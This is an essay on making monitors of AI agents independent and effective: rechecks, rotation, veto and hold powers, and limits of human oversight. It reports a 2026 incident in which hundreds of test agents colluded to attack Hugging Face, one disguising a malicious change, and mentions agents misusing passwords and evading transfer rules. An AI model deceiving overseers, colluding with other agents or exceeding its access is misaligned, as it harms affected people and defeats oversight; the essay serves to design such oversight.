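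Rechecks should be easier for AI agents than for chimney emissions. The colleges typically measured about ten days after the auditor, when the plant might have been burning different fuel or running at a different load, so a mismatch didn't prove that the auditor had misreported. If nobody can alter the software company's logs, a second reader can see exactly what the monitor saw, even days later. Duflo and colleagues describe their rechecks as a good substitute for the planted violations in Rahman's contract. The two could complement each other here, because a recheck also covers the operator's own conduct.

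### Rotation

A monitor who stays for years may become friends with the people he watches. He may also get used to the place and stop looking closely. Restaurant inspections in Florida show the second effect. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, even after adjusting for how strict each inspector generally was.

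Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors pay closer attention the first time they visit a place. That makes the result relevant even to a monitor who never speaks to the operator. He could see the same odd command in the agents' logs every day for a month, notice that nothing bad happens, and stop asking why the agents need it.

It also suggests that rotation every few years would do little to keep inspectors attentive, since the extra attention a new inspector brings seems to fade quickly. The study counts reported violations, not harm, so some of the extra findings could be small matters that an experienced inspector had sensibly learned to ignore.

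Short and colleagues similarly found that factory audit teams reported fewer violations at suppliers they had visited before. They present this in *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) as support for rotating auditors to prevent capture. But the teams were not randomly assigned, and the pattern could reflect fading attention as easily as capture.

In the same data, teams with less experience or less training reported fewer violations, as did all-male teams. Auditors with more audit-specific training found more violations, but those with higher educational credentials did not find significantly more. If the software company replaces its monitor, someone who has practised reading agents' logs may be a better choice than someone with an advanced degree in computer science.

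Rotation also loses knowledge of the site. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* that fraud in US companies' accounts was more likely during an audit firm's first three years with the company, and no more likely after a long relationship. New auditors may miss fraud because they don't yet know the business. But a company about to commit fraud may change its auditor first, which would produce the same pattern. Duflo and colleagues accept that longer assignments may be better when an auditor needs time to learn a client's books.

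Gujarat's old system already required plants to change auditors after three years, but auditors still falsified many of their readings. The plant chose each new auditor, who had the same reason to please it as the last. Rotation therefore seems to add little unless someone other than the monitored firm picks the replacement.

How much knowledge a monitor loses depends on what he is watching. It could take him a year to learn how the hospital billing system works and how the operator organises her week. What he knows about the agents goes out of date whenever the company replaces their model, perhaps several times a year. Outdated knowledge could even mislead an experienced monitor, because a habit that was harmless in the old model might be harmful in the new one. The NRC's seven-year limit for resident inspectors suits reactors, which change slowly, but it would probably be too long for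 someone who watches AI agents.

### Reporting line

Even a monitor who is independent of the firm he watches may go easy on it because his own superiors would prefer good news. This is hard to study because different monitors usually watch different firms, so one monitor's reports may be more favorable because the firm is better run, not because the monitor is more lenient.

US bank supervision provides an unusual way around the problem. State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and for many of these banks the two take turns rating them. The timetable is set in advance, so it does not depend on how the bank is doing. Both supervisors use the same scale, from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in critical condition. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) compared the ratings that the two supervisors gave the same bank.

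Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly reversed this by upgrading more often when their turn came again. A bank's condition changes over time, but there is no reason for those changes to follow whose turn it is, so most of the difference must come from the supervisors.

Under federal supervisors, the banks also reported worse loans, lower profits and more capital relative to their assets. They seem to have become more candid about losses, more cautious, or both.

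A difference in ratings could mean that the state supervisors were too lenient or that the federal supervisors were too harsh. Agarwal and colleagues found that where state supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones, more banks later failed and fewer repaid the government aid they had received. This suggests that the state ratings were often too generous, although lenient states may also have differed in other ways.

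Neither supervisor took orders from the bank. The data best fit the explanation that state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy, which could suffer if a bank had to cut its lending. Some state agencies also had fewer resources. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient for their own benefit, for example because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

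In the same way, the software company's monitor could come to share the board's interest in fast output. A monitor who reported to the hospitals instead might grade the same work lower, but he would also be biased, because hospitals lose little if the company works too slowly.

The company could copy the alternating design to find out. A second monitor with a different reporting line could grade some weeks, and the board could compare the two sets of grades. The board should choose the weeks at random and keep them secret until the work is done. Otherwise, the operator could save her riskier releases for the more lenient monitor. Individual grades are noisy, so the comparison might take most of a year. If the monitors rate the agents alike but disagree about the operator, the board would have some reason to suspect that one monitor is being lenient with her or that the other is treating her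 unfairly.

### Protection from dismissal

There is good evidence that people judge differently when their own job is in question, though it comes from courtrooms. Judges in Washington State have to win elections to stay in office. Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, found that the same judges, applying the same law, gave sentences for serious crimes that were about 10% longer just before an election than just after one. A monitor might also grade differently just before their contract is up for renewal.

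No comparable study shows that banning the dismissal of monitors inside organisations makes them report more. There is, however, experience with two legal protections, one of which has recently failed.

Inspectors general audit and investigate US federal agencies from the inside, and report to both the head of the agency and Congress. The president can remove them, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and, under a 2022 amendment, detailed reasons specific to that removal. On 24 January 2025, President Trump removed about 17 of them at once without giving this notice. The emails dismissing them mentioned only changing priorities.

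Eight of the removed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that removing them had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. She thought reinstatement would achieve little because the president could give the required notice and remove them again 30 days later.

The notice rule was designed to give Congress time to object, but it did not make inspectors general hard to remove. It would have protected them better if Congress had been willing to defend them. Acting replacements continued the work, but those who hope to be appointed permanently have a reason to be careful about what they publish. Nobody has yet measured whether the reports have become milder.

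*Data protection officers* in the European Union have stronger formal protection. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires public bodies and many companies to appoint an officer, who advises the organisation on the law and monitors whether it complies. Under Article 38, the organisation may not instruct the officer on how to carry out these tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for doing so. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

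The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) that data protection officers have a conflict of interest if their other duties let them decide why and how the organisation processes personal data. This is similar to the rule that a monitor should not decide what the AI system does.

An employer can get around the GDPR's ban on dismissing data protection officers for performing their tasks by giving another reason. In *Leistritz* (2022), a German company had dismissed its officer, saying that it was reorganising the department. German law is stricter than the GDPR and allows dismissal only for a serious cause. The Court of Justice accepted the stricter rule, provided that a company can still remove an officer who is unqualified or fails to do the job.

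An employer can also keep the officer but make the job impossible. European data protection authorities surveyed officers and their organisations in 2023. The problems they reported in January 2024 included officers who had too few resources, had conflicting duties, or did not report to top management. A monitor in the software company could likewise be safe from dismissal but powerless if the company never gave him access to the operator's records.

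Strong protection also covers monitors who are lazy or unfair. This would be a particular problem in AI, where someone who understood the agents well two years ago may no longer understand them. A fixed term of two or three years, with earlier dismissal only for a cause stated in writing, would limit the damage. If the term is renewable, though, the monitor has a reason to please whoever decides on renewal, as the judges did with voters in an election year.

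### Jobs at the monitored company

Many monitors could earn more at the firms they watch. People usually fear, as Beim did, that monitors will go easy on a future employer. But a monitor who hopes to move might also try to impress employers by being thorough. Economists have found evidence for both effects.

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces stock market rules, often leave for law firms that defend companies against it. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 284 of these lawyers through 336 civil cases about misleading accounts. On the whole, the lawyers who later joined such firms had pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps because law firms want to hire people who have beaten them in court. However, there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington.

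Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced bank regulators' careers from published CVs. They found that more regulators left for the private sector in periods of intense enforcement, when banks presumably most needed people who understood the rules. This too fits poorly with the usual fear about regulators. If banks mainly rewarded leniency with jobs, one would expect fewer regulators to leave in those periods.

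The clearest evidence on the other side comes from credit analysts, who work for rating agencies and assess how likely companies are to repay their debts. Some later take jobs at companies they rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared these analysts' ratings with another agency's ratings of the same companies. Before they moved, the analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers, but not those of the other companies they covered.

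These findings can be reconciled. An SEC lawyer who wants to work for any law firm benefits from a reputation for skill, while an analyst who wants to work for one particular company benefits from that company's goodwill. A ban on joining the monitored company should therefore do more good than a ban on joining the industry, and it would deter fewer applicants. This is an inference from other professions, and none of the three studies tested a ban.

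The distinction may be less useful in AI because so few companies develop the most capable systems. A monitor barred from joining one of them could lose a large share of his potential employers, and he might expect its competitors to prefer someone who had been easy to work with. The company would probably have to pay him more to accept the restriction.

### What the software company could copy

| Safeguard | Threat | Evidence | Cost |
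|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assignment, fixed pay and rechecks | The monitor pleases whoever hires and pays him | Strong for the full package: Duflo and colleagues found about 80% fewer false reports | About $1,300 per plant in Gujarat, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment |
| Rotation | Fading attention, friendship with the operator | Moderate: Jin and Lee found 13–18% more violations with a new inspector | Lost knowledge of the site |
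| Separate reporting line | Superiors who prefer good news | Moderate: Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often | A second set of monitors, and disagreements to resolve |
| Protection from dismissal | Retaliation for a bad report | Weak: mostly legal experience, with no direct test | Bad monitors are harder to remove |
| Limits on later jobs | Favours for a future employer | Mixed: leniency towards a specific employer, often the reverse towards an industry | Higher pay, fewer applicants |

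The board could begin with the monitor's contract. Its committee should choose him and pay him from its own budget, enough to cover the hours needed to read full logs. In Gujarat, the old price of an audit was too low to cover honest work, and a monitor given one day a week to review 10,000 changes would similarly have too little time to do the work properly. The committee could appoint him for a fixed three-year term and bar him from joining the company for two years afterwards.

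The contract should also say what happens if the company breaks it. A rule protected the inspectors general, and they won in court, but they did not get their jobs back. Requiring the company to pay the monitor a year's salary if it dismisses him without a written cause would at least make the dismissal expensive. The committee could also require the company to send the monitor's last report to every board member before he leaves.

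Rechecks would take more work. Suppose an outside reader regrades one week in five, chosen at random by the committee after the monitor has submitted his grade. If the reader notices 80% of what the monitor left out, each cover-up has a 16% chance of being exposed. A monitor who covers up for the operator five times has a 58% chance of being exposed at least once, so a lasting arrangement between them becomes risky.

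The reader needs the full logs and the records of the operator's actions, not the agents' summaries. The Gujarat colleges likewise took their own samples at the plant instead of relying on the auditors' figures.

The committee could use a different reader every few months, which would bring in the fresh attention that Jin and Lee found while the monitor stays long enough to learn the billing system. If the board could afford only one addition to a monitor it already hires and pays itself, rechecks would be the best choice, because they can reveal a monitor who is corrupt, inattentive, or misled by the agents. Gujarat had not put rechecks into practice four years after it adopted the rest, so the board should set aside the money for them before it hires anyone.

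## Should the monitor be able to stop the system, or only rate and report?

Once the board has chosen a monitor and arranged for someone to recheck his grades, it has to decide what he may do about the problems he finds. So far he can only grade and report. The table lists seven powers, roughly in order of how much each intrudes on the operator's work. Researchers have measured few of the powers' effects, so most entries are guesses based on the incentives involved.

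| Power | Speed of the work | Blame when something goes wrong | What the operator shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the logs | No delay | Stays with the operator | Whatever the logs record |
| Question the operator | A few minutes per question | Stays mostly with the operator | Often more, since she can explain odd-looking commands |
| Rate the work | No direct delay, though she may slow down to protect her grade | Reaches the monitor if he graded a bad week well | Less about anything that would lower the grade |
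| Report upward | No delay until the board reacts | Reaches the board once it knows | Less about incidents, unless he would find them anyway |
| Publish | Little delay to the work, but the company's lawyers will want to read the text first | Falls on the company, in public | Less, because customers and competitors will read it |
| Countersign | Everything that needs a signature waits | Falls on both people who signed | Whatever gets her the signature |
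| Stop | Only the stopped work waits | Reaches the monitor for whatever he let through | Least about doubtful plans that he might halt |

Requiring a monitor to countersign every change slows work more than giving him the power to stop it. All 10,000 changes a week would wait for his signature, much as orders in the Red Army waited for the commissar's. With the power to stop work, he delays only what he stops. How much a right to publish matters depends on what the company lets the monitor publish, which outside evaluators of AI systems have to negotiate.

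People with the power to prevent harm tend to be blamed when it happens. Aghion and Tirole point to a view in legal writing that a superior with direct power to intervene should share the liability when a subordinate cannot pay for the damage. A monitor with the power to stop the system could expect people to ask, after every incident, why he had not used it. Reporting an incident could then mean reporting his own failure, as with the commissars of 1937.

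### What a right to overrule is worth

Aghion and Tirole model a superior and a subordinate who have to choose a project. Neither knows at first which projects are good, but both can put effort into finding out. If the superior finds out, he picks the project he likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate finds out, she proposes her own favourite and he approves it, because he might choose something worse by himself. In that case she effectively makes the decision, although he has the formal authority.

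A monitor who has to approve thousands of changes he doesn't understand will probably approve most of what the operator sends him. His signature would then delay the company's work and add little safety. In Aghion and Tirole's model, overload makes this problem worse, and so does urgency, because a superior who loses money by waiting investigates less before he approves. They also suggest, without a formal proof, that a subordinate whose plan would not survive scrutiny may submit it late on purpose, so a last-minute release request may deserve more attention than usual.

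An uninformed monitor can still use a veto to demand evidence. If some proposals would do real damage, and the system can prove that a particular one would not, the monitor can refuse to approve it until the system does so. For example, a monitor who can understand a test of a firewall change, but not the change itself, might refuse every change that arrives without a test showing that the billing records remain closed to the internet.

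Close control also discourages the person under it. In the model, what the subordinate gains by investigating is

(1 − *E*) × *b*,

where *b* is the value to her of getting her own favourite project and *E* is the probability that the superior learns enough to overrule her. Suppose the operator would gain 100 from a better way to release updates. Looking for it is worth 80 to her if the monitor has a 20% chance of knowing enough to overrule her, but only 20 if he has an 80% chance. In the second case she will put much less work into the search.

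This result depends on nobody knowing beforehand which choices are bad. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with embezzlement and tax evasion, where both sides know what is forbidden and closer checking makes people behave better. The board can therefore forbid the operator to relabel failed runs, and check closely for it, without discouraging her from improving the work. A veto would do more damage on matters of judgement, such as how to divide a task among the agents.

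The operator may also tell the monitor less if he can overrule her. Suppose her own plan is worth 100 to her, the plan he would choose is worth 30 to her, and she has a 60% chance of coming up with a plan to propose. She can expect 60 if he knows nothing and 30 if he knows everything, so she has a reason to withhold information from him. If his choice were worth 80 to her, she would gain by informing him. In the basic model, a subordinate whom nobody can overrule never loses by sharing what she knows. A monitor without a veto might therefore hear more about doubtful plans, although his Friday grade still gives her some reason to keep quiet.

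### Taking the veto away from monitors in Punjab

In the Pakistani province of Punjab, procurement officers buy everyday supplies for public offices. Monitors in the Accountant General's office must approve the spending and can delay it by asking for more documents. For *The allocation of authority in organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the provincial government to move some of this authority from the monitors to the officers.

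The experiment covered about 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive more autonomy, performance pay, both, or neither. Officers with more autonomy could spend some cash without prior approval. For their other purchases, the monitors could ask only for the documents on a fixed list.

Officers could get lower prices by buying worse goods, so the researchers recorded the features of each item and compared the prices of similar items. Autonomy alone lowered prices by about 9% without lowering quality. Performance pay alone had little effect on average.

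Both results depended on how the monitor behaved. Some monitors tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year, and autonomy lowered prices more under them. Performance pay worked only under the others, perhaps because a bonus for good purchases means little to an officer who cannot get them approved. The slow monitors' power to block purchases was costing the government money, although it was meant to protect public funds.

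This is the strongest evidence so far against giving monitors a veto by default. It comes from officials spending real budgets, and because the researchers assigned autonomy at random, better officers were no more likely to receive it. A board that gives its monitor a veto is trusting him to use it promptly and well, and it may not know him well enough to do that. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the study, concludes that elaborate checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places. It recommends greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards, which would leave the monitor with most of his other powers. It also warns that autonomy might attract dishonest officers in the long run, although weaker powers to obstruct might also attract better monitors.

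However, an officer who overpays for paper does limited damage, and he can get a better price next time. No purchase in the experiment could have exposed hospital records to the internet. A veto that raised ordinary costs by 9% but prevented one disaster in ten years might be worth having, and an experiment of this size and length would probably not detect that benefit. The autonomy treatment also gave officers both ready cash and less paperwork, so it doesn't show how much approval alone added to costs.

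### Committees that can only recommend a stop

Patients can die if a clinical trial is stopped too late. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* describes how early trials typically left monitoring to the investigators or funders, often with the accumulating results widely known. Many large trials now have a *data monitoring committee*, a small group, usually doctors and at least one statistician, who take no part in running the trial.

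In many trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the new treatment. The committee can find out, so it can compare deaths and side effects in the two groups during the trial. The FDA, the US agency that regulates medicines, advised in 2006 that normally only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports should see these comparisons. A sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) who saw the new treatment doing worse might be tempted to change the trial in its favor.

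A clinical trial's data monitoring committee can recommend stopping the trial, but the sponsor decides. The FDA's draft revision of its advice, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), would leave that decision with the sponsor, according to a law firm's summary, McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring* (2024). The FDA would, however, like sponsors to tell it about every recommendation that concerns the product's safety.

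An advisory power is usually enough here because the sponsor has not seen how the two groups compare, so it has little basis for overruling the committee. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the sponsor has the formal authority but the committee has much of the real authority. In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, a trial that tests whether doctors can safely stop giving some patients antibiotics, the leaders hear only whether the committee recommends continuing, not the interim results.

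The two sides also agree on many of the rules before any results come in. For example, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the protocol of a bowel cancer trial, provides for the trial to end after its first interim analysis if less than half of the experimental group has had complete surgery. The steering committee makes the final decision, but it must notify the ethics committee if it does not follow the monitors' advice, which makes it hard to ignore a warning quietly.

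A monitoring committee can also recommend something milder than a stop. The FDA mentions lowering doses, excluding patients at particular risk, and pausing enrolment until the committee has resolved a doubt. The FDA also says it is usually appropriate to require less proof of harm than of benefit before ending a trial early. But the committee has to allow for false alarms, because it looks at the data several times. If a treatment has no effect, one test at the usual 5% level will give a false positive 5% of the time, while five tests spread evenly over the trial will give at least one about 14% of the time. A monitor who searches the agents' logs every day for unusual patterns has the same problem.

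The software company could copy much of this. The board and the monitor could agree in advance on which findings warrant a halt, and the company could tell the hospitals whenever it rejected the monitor's advice. The committee's advantage in information would be harder to copy, because the operator usually knows more about the work than the monitor does and can dispute his findings in detail.

Trials also move slowly. The committee in the antibiotics trial held its first two meetings in May 2023 and October 2025. In that time, the company's agents would make well over a million changes. Between meetings, a doctor who sees a patient react badly can adjust the treatment without asking the committee. An advisory monitor likewise needs someone else who can act at once.

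### How likely should harm be before anyone stops the work?

The answer depends on what a mistake costs in each direction. Suppose an incident would cost the company 1,000, and a stop that prevents it costs 20 in lost work. If *p* is the probability of an incident when the work continues, stopping pays when

*p* × 1,000 > 20, so *p* > 2%.

The monitor and the operator each bear only part of these losses. Suppose the monitor would lose 100 in reputation if he missed an incident, but only 0.1 if he stopped the system, for the trouble of writing a note. He gains by stopping whenever *p* is above 0.1 ÷ 100, or 0.1%. The operator would bear 50 of the harm from an incident and lose 10 of her bonus if the system were stopped, so she will wait until *p* reaches 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. Even if both are honest and agree completely about the risk, they will disagree about whether to stop the system whenever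 *p* is between 0.1% and 20%.

Suppose the company gets 100 warnings a month. In 90 of them the chance of an incident is 1%, and in the other ten it is 10%. The monitor would stop the work every time, at a cost of 2,000. The operator would never stop it, and the incidents would cost 1,900 on average. A board that knew the probabilities would stop only the ten serious cases, which would cost 200 for the stops and an average of 900 for incidents among the rest, or 1,100 in total. With these numbers, moving the power to stop work from the operator to the monitor raises the average cost from 1,900 to 2,000. With more serious warnings and fewer trivial ones, it would lower the cost.

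It may be better to change what the operator and the monitor each lose by stopping the system. If the company protected the operator's bonus so that a justified stop cost her 1 instead of 10, she would stop at 2%, as the company would want. The board could also charge the monitor 2 for each stop, which would raise his threshold to 2%, but he might then hesitate over a danger that is hard to judge. Protecting the operator's bonus seems the better place to start, since she is often the first to notice that something is wrong. Real probabilities are much harder to estimate than these, though, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten could matter more than who has the power to stop the system.

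Suppose the monitor could instead hold one action for an hour, at a cost of 1, and that the hour was enough to find out whether the danger was real. Holding would then be worthwhile if the probability of real danger was above about 0.1%, which is roughly the threshold at which he would act anyway. His caution causes large losses when he can halt all 400 agents for a day, but it is reasonable when he can delay only one action.

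In the example, 100 holds would cause a loss of 100, and stopping the roughly two real dangers among them would add about 40. The total of about 140 is far below 1,100. But if the investigation recognised only half of the real dangers, the total would rise to about 1,070, so most of the benefit depends on how well the investigation recognises them.

### Agents that act faster than anyone can read

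The monitor can stop an action only if he sees it in time. An agent can find a password, change a firewall rule and download a package before he has finished reading the log of its previous task. Reviewing every change before release, at ten minutes each, would take about 42 people working full time, and even they might miss a lot because human attention is limited. The company therefore has to decide which few actions are important enough for a person to review before they happen.

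*Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes that AI systems ask a human for approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or dismissing an employee. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "okay", and the AI system might have to teach them the background and even quiz them. Even a modest version would be useful, for example when an AI assistant is about to spend someone's money or give their password to another website.

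The speaker calls the idea deeply flawed and concedes that there would be strong pressure to drop it because it slows things down. He worries more that regulators might be pressured to require approval for too many things to protect jobs. That would resemble the slow approvals in Punjab, and a regulator's rule would be harder to change than one company's.

In the proposal, the AI system enforces the limit. This would be risky for the software company, because the agent that used an engineer's password without permission might also misjudge which actions are consequential. The server could instead enforce the limit by refusing certain actions until a person releases them. Such *automatic holds* might cover firewall changes, the use of stored passwords and the deletion of records or logs. They should also apply to the operator's own commands, since she could otherwise bypass them by carrying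 out the actions by hand.

If 20 changes a week fall under these rules, reviewing each for ten minutes takes a little over three hours. If the software also holds 1% of the remaining changes by mistake, the reviewer has another 100 to examine, which takes about 17 more hours. The reviewer might start releasing changes without reading them. Agents can also avoid a rule that covers only large transfers of records by making many small ones, whether or not the operator told them to. Somebody has to look for such patterns and adjust the rules.

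Requiring prior approval can discourage people from taking initiative, but it probably has little such effect on AI agents. The discouragement that Aghion and Tirole describe comes from what the subordinate stands to gain, and an AI agent has no bonus to lose when somebody overrules it. The company still loses time, but this difference is a reason to control the agents' actions more tightly than the operator's judgement. However, a developer who trained agents to avoid delays could end up with agents that avoid the checks.

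Who gives the approval also matters. If the monitor releases a firewall change and it exposes the billing records, he will have to grade a decision he shared. He could have the power to place a hold but not to release one. A manager on call who earns no output bonus could decide within the hour, and the monitor would report on that decision as he does on the operator's. The board also has to decide what happens if the manager does not answer. The hold should probably continue for a deletion that nobody can undo, but it could expire for a change that the company can reverse in minutes.

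Everything else can go ahead and be reviewed afterwards. Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement, in which the subordinate starts work without approval and the superior can reverse it later at a large loss. Suppose a reversal loses the superior 20. The superior will leave alone a choice that is worse by 5 and reverse one that is worse by 200, so the subordinate keeps her freedom in small matters without a rule defining which matters are small. In the software company, this works for faulty billing code, which the company can replace, but not for hospital records that strangers have already copied.

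## Can a human monitor judge an AI system that outperforms them?

The monitor has to recognise a problem before he can use any of the powers the board gives him, and this gets harder as the agents improve. Suppose next year's agents write better code than anyone at the software company, and the monitor is a competent programmer who could not have written most of it himself. He may not have time to read every change, or may not understand some of those he reads. His attention may fade after the first hundred changes. The agents may also talk him out of a correct judgement.

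Independence solves none of these problems, because an honest monitor can still run out of time or misunderstand what he reads. Independence may even make it harder to find a monitor who understands the agents, because the people who know them best usually work for the operator or the company that developed the model.

### More than anyone can read

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, went to OpenAI's offices to find out what the agents had done and why. They spent six days there in three visits between the end of July and the middle of August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the researchers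 worked.

About 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with each other, had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents had joined the attack. OpenAI also gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent.

Around 63,000 of the posts were ordinary messages. Reading each one for ten seconds would take 175 hours, or about six ten-hour days for three people. That excludes the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the average transcript was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading full time would need some 65 years to finish them all.

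The researchers therefore left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These *analysis agents* went through the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans. The researchers then read the passages the agents picked out and checked as much as they could.

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages for the researchers to read. The pages were often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, including one for attempts to evade security checks, the researchers didn't have time to take in much of the final analysis.

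The researchers also caught several errors by the analysis agents. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had another analysis agent review the case, it replied that the first account might have made the agent's conduct sound too serious, since other agents had approved the change.

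METR expects more errors remain. It could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied, because GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models involved in the incident. The researchers found no specific lie but were not confident they would have noticed one. They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

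A resident monitor has more time than the researchers' six days, and their results improved somewhat as they refined their instructions. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But the three researchers had more expertise than most monitors will, and they used about $400,000 worth of computing. The monitor in the software company would have less of both, and would still have to choose between reading only a small part of the logs himself and trusting a machine to read the rest.

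### Judging work he could not have done

The METR and Redwood researchers study AI agents for a living, but they still misunderstood some of what they read. They thought one term in the messages was the name of a project phase, and didn't learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the data together.

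The software company's monitor would probably take such questions to the operator, although he is also judging her. The board could reduce this dependence by choosing a monitor who has run similar agents at another company, and by letting him run a few on test data to keep his knowledge current.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight lawmakers expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate. Green wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that human oversight of it works, and to let the public review the case for using it.

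Later research supports his doubts, although people do not simply obey the machine. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on hiring and lending for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a successful investment to pay back to a lender. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking were each shown 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair, as if to hire them or lend to them. They earned more if the people they chose did well.

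About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed neither AI closely, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. Even when the AI graded one candidate clearly higher, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The advice still influenced them. Without AI, they favoured women somewhat. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men instead, even though the researchers had told them about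 this bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The AI was trained on the same 528 people, so its advice was probably better here than it would be for new applicants. Even so, the result suggests that warning a monitor against trusting the agents isn't enough, because he could distrust them in general and still repeat their mistakes.

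The professionals were making the decisions, so their position was closer to the operator's than to the monitor's. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests above their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. A separate reporting line might reduce that problem. But the participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A monitor who reports to the board would have the same complaints. The summary of the research by the Commission's EU Policy Lab, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

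### Does help from AI weaken the monitor's own skill?

A monitor who uses AI to direct his attention may become worse at directing it himself. Some evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on screen during the examination.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* explains, it compared their examinations without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

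The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to point something out. But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the extra workload could also explain part of the fall. The season or the mix of patients might also have made a difference, because nobody assigned the examinations at random.

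A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but almost none of that apparent gain over their starting rate remained once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and other factors.

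The Norwegian results don't settle whether doctors lose skill by using the software. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and the software helped the experienced doctors so little that they may never have come to depend on it. The studies also differed in that the Polish centres kept using the software for other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors knew it was gone. Skill loss is a reasonable worry, but it hasn't been established.

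The software company could guard against this loss of skill with little effort. The monitor could read some logs without AI every week, and the board could record how many planted violations he finds with and without its help. If he found fewer without AI over several months, while the planted violations stayed equally difficult, the board would know that he needed more practice.

### When the agents answer back

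So far the monitor has only read what the agents wrote for other purposes. He may also want to ask an agent why it changed a firewall rule, and the agent may be very good at convincing him that the change was harmless.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 written conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

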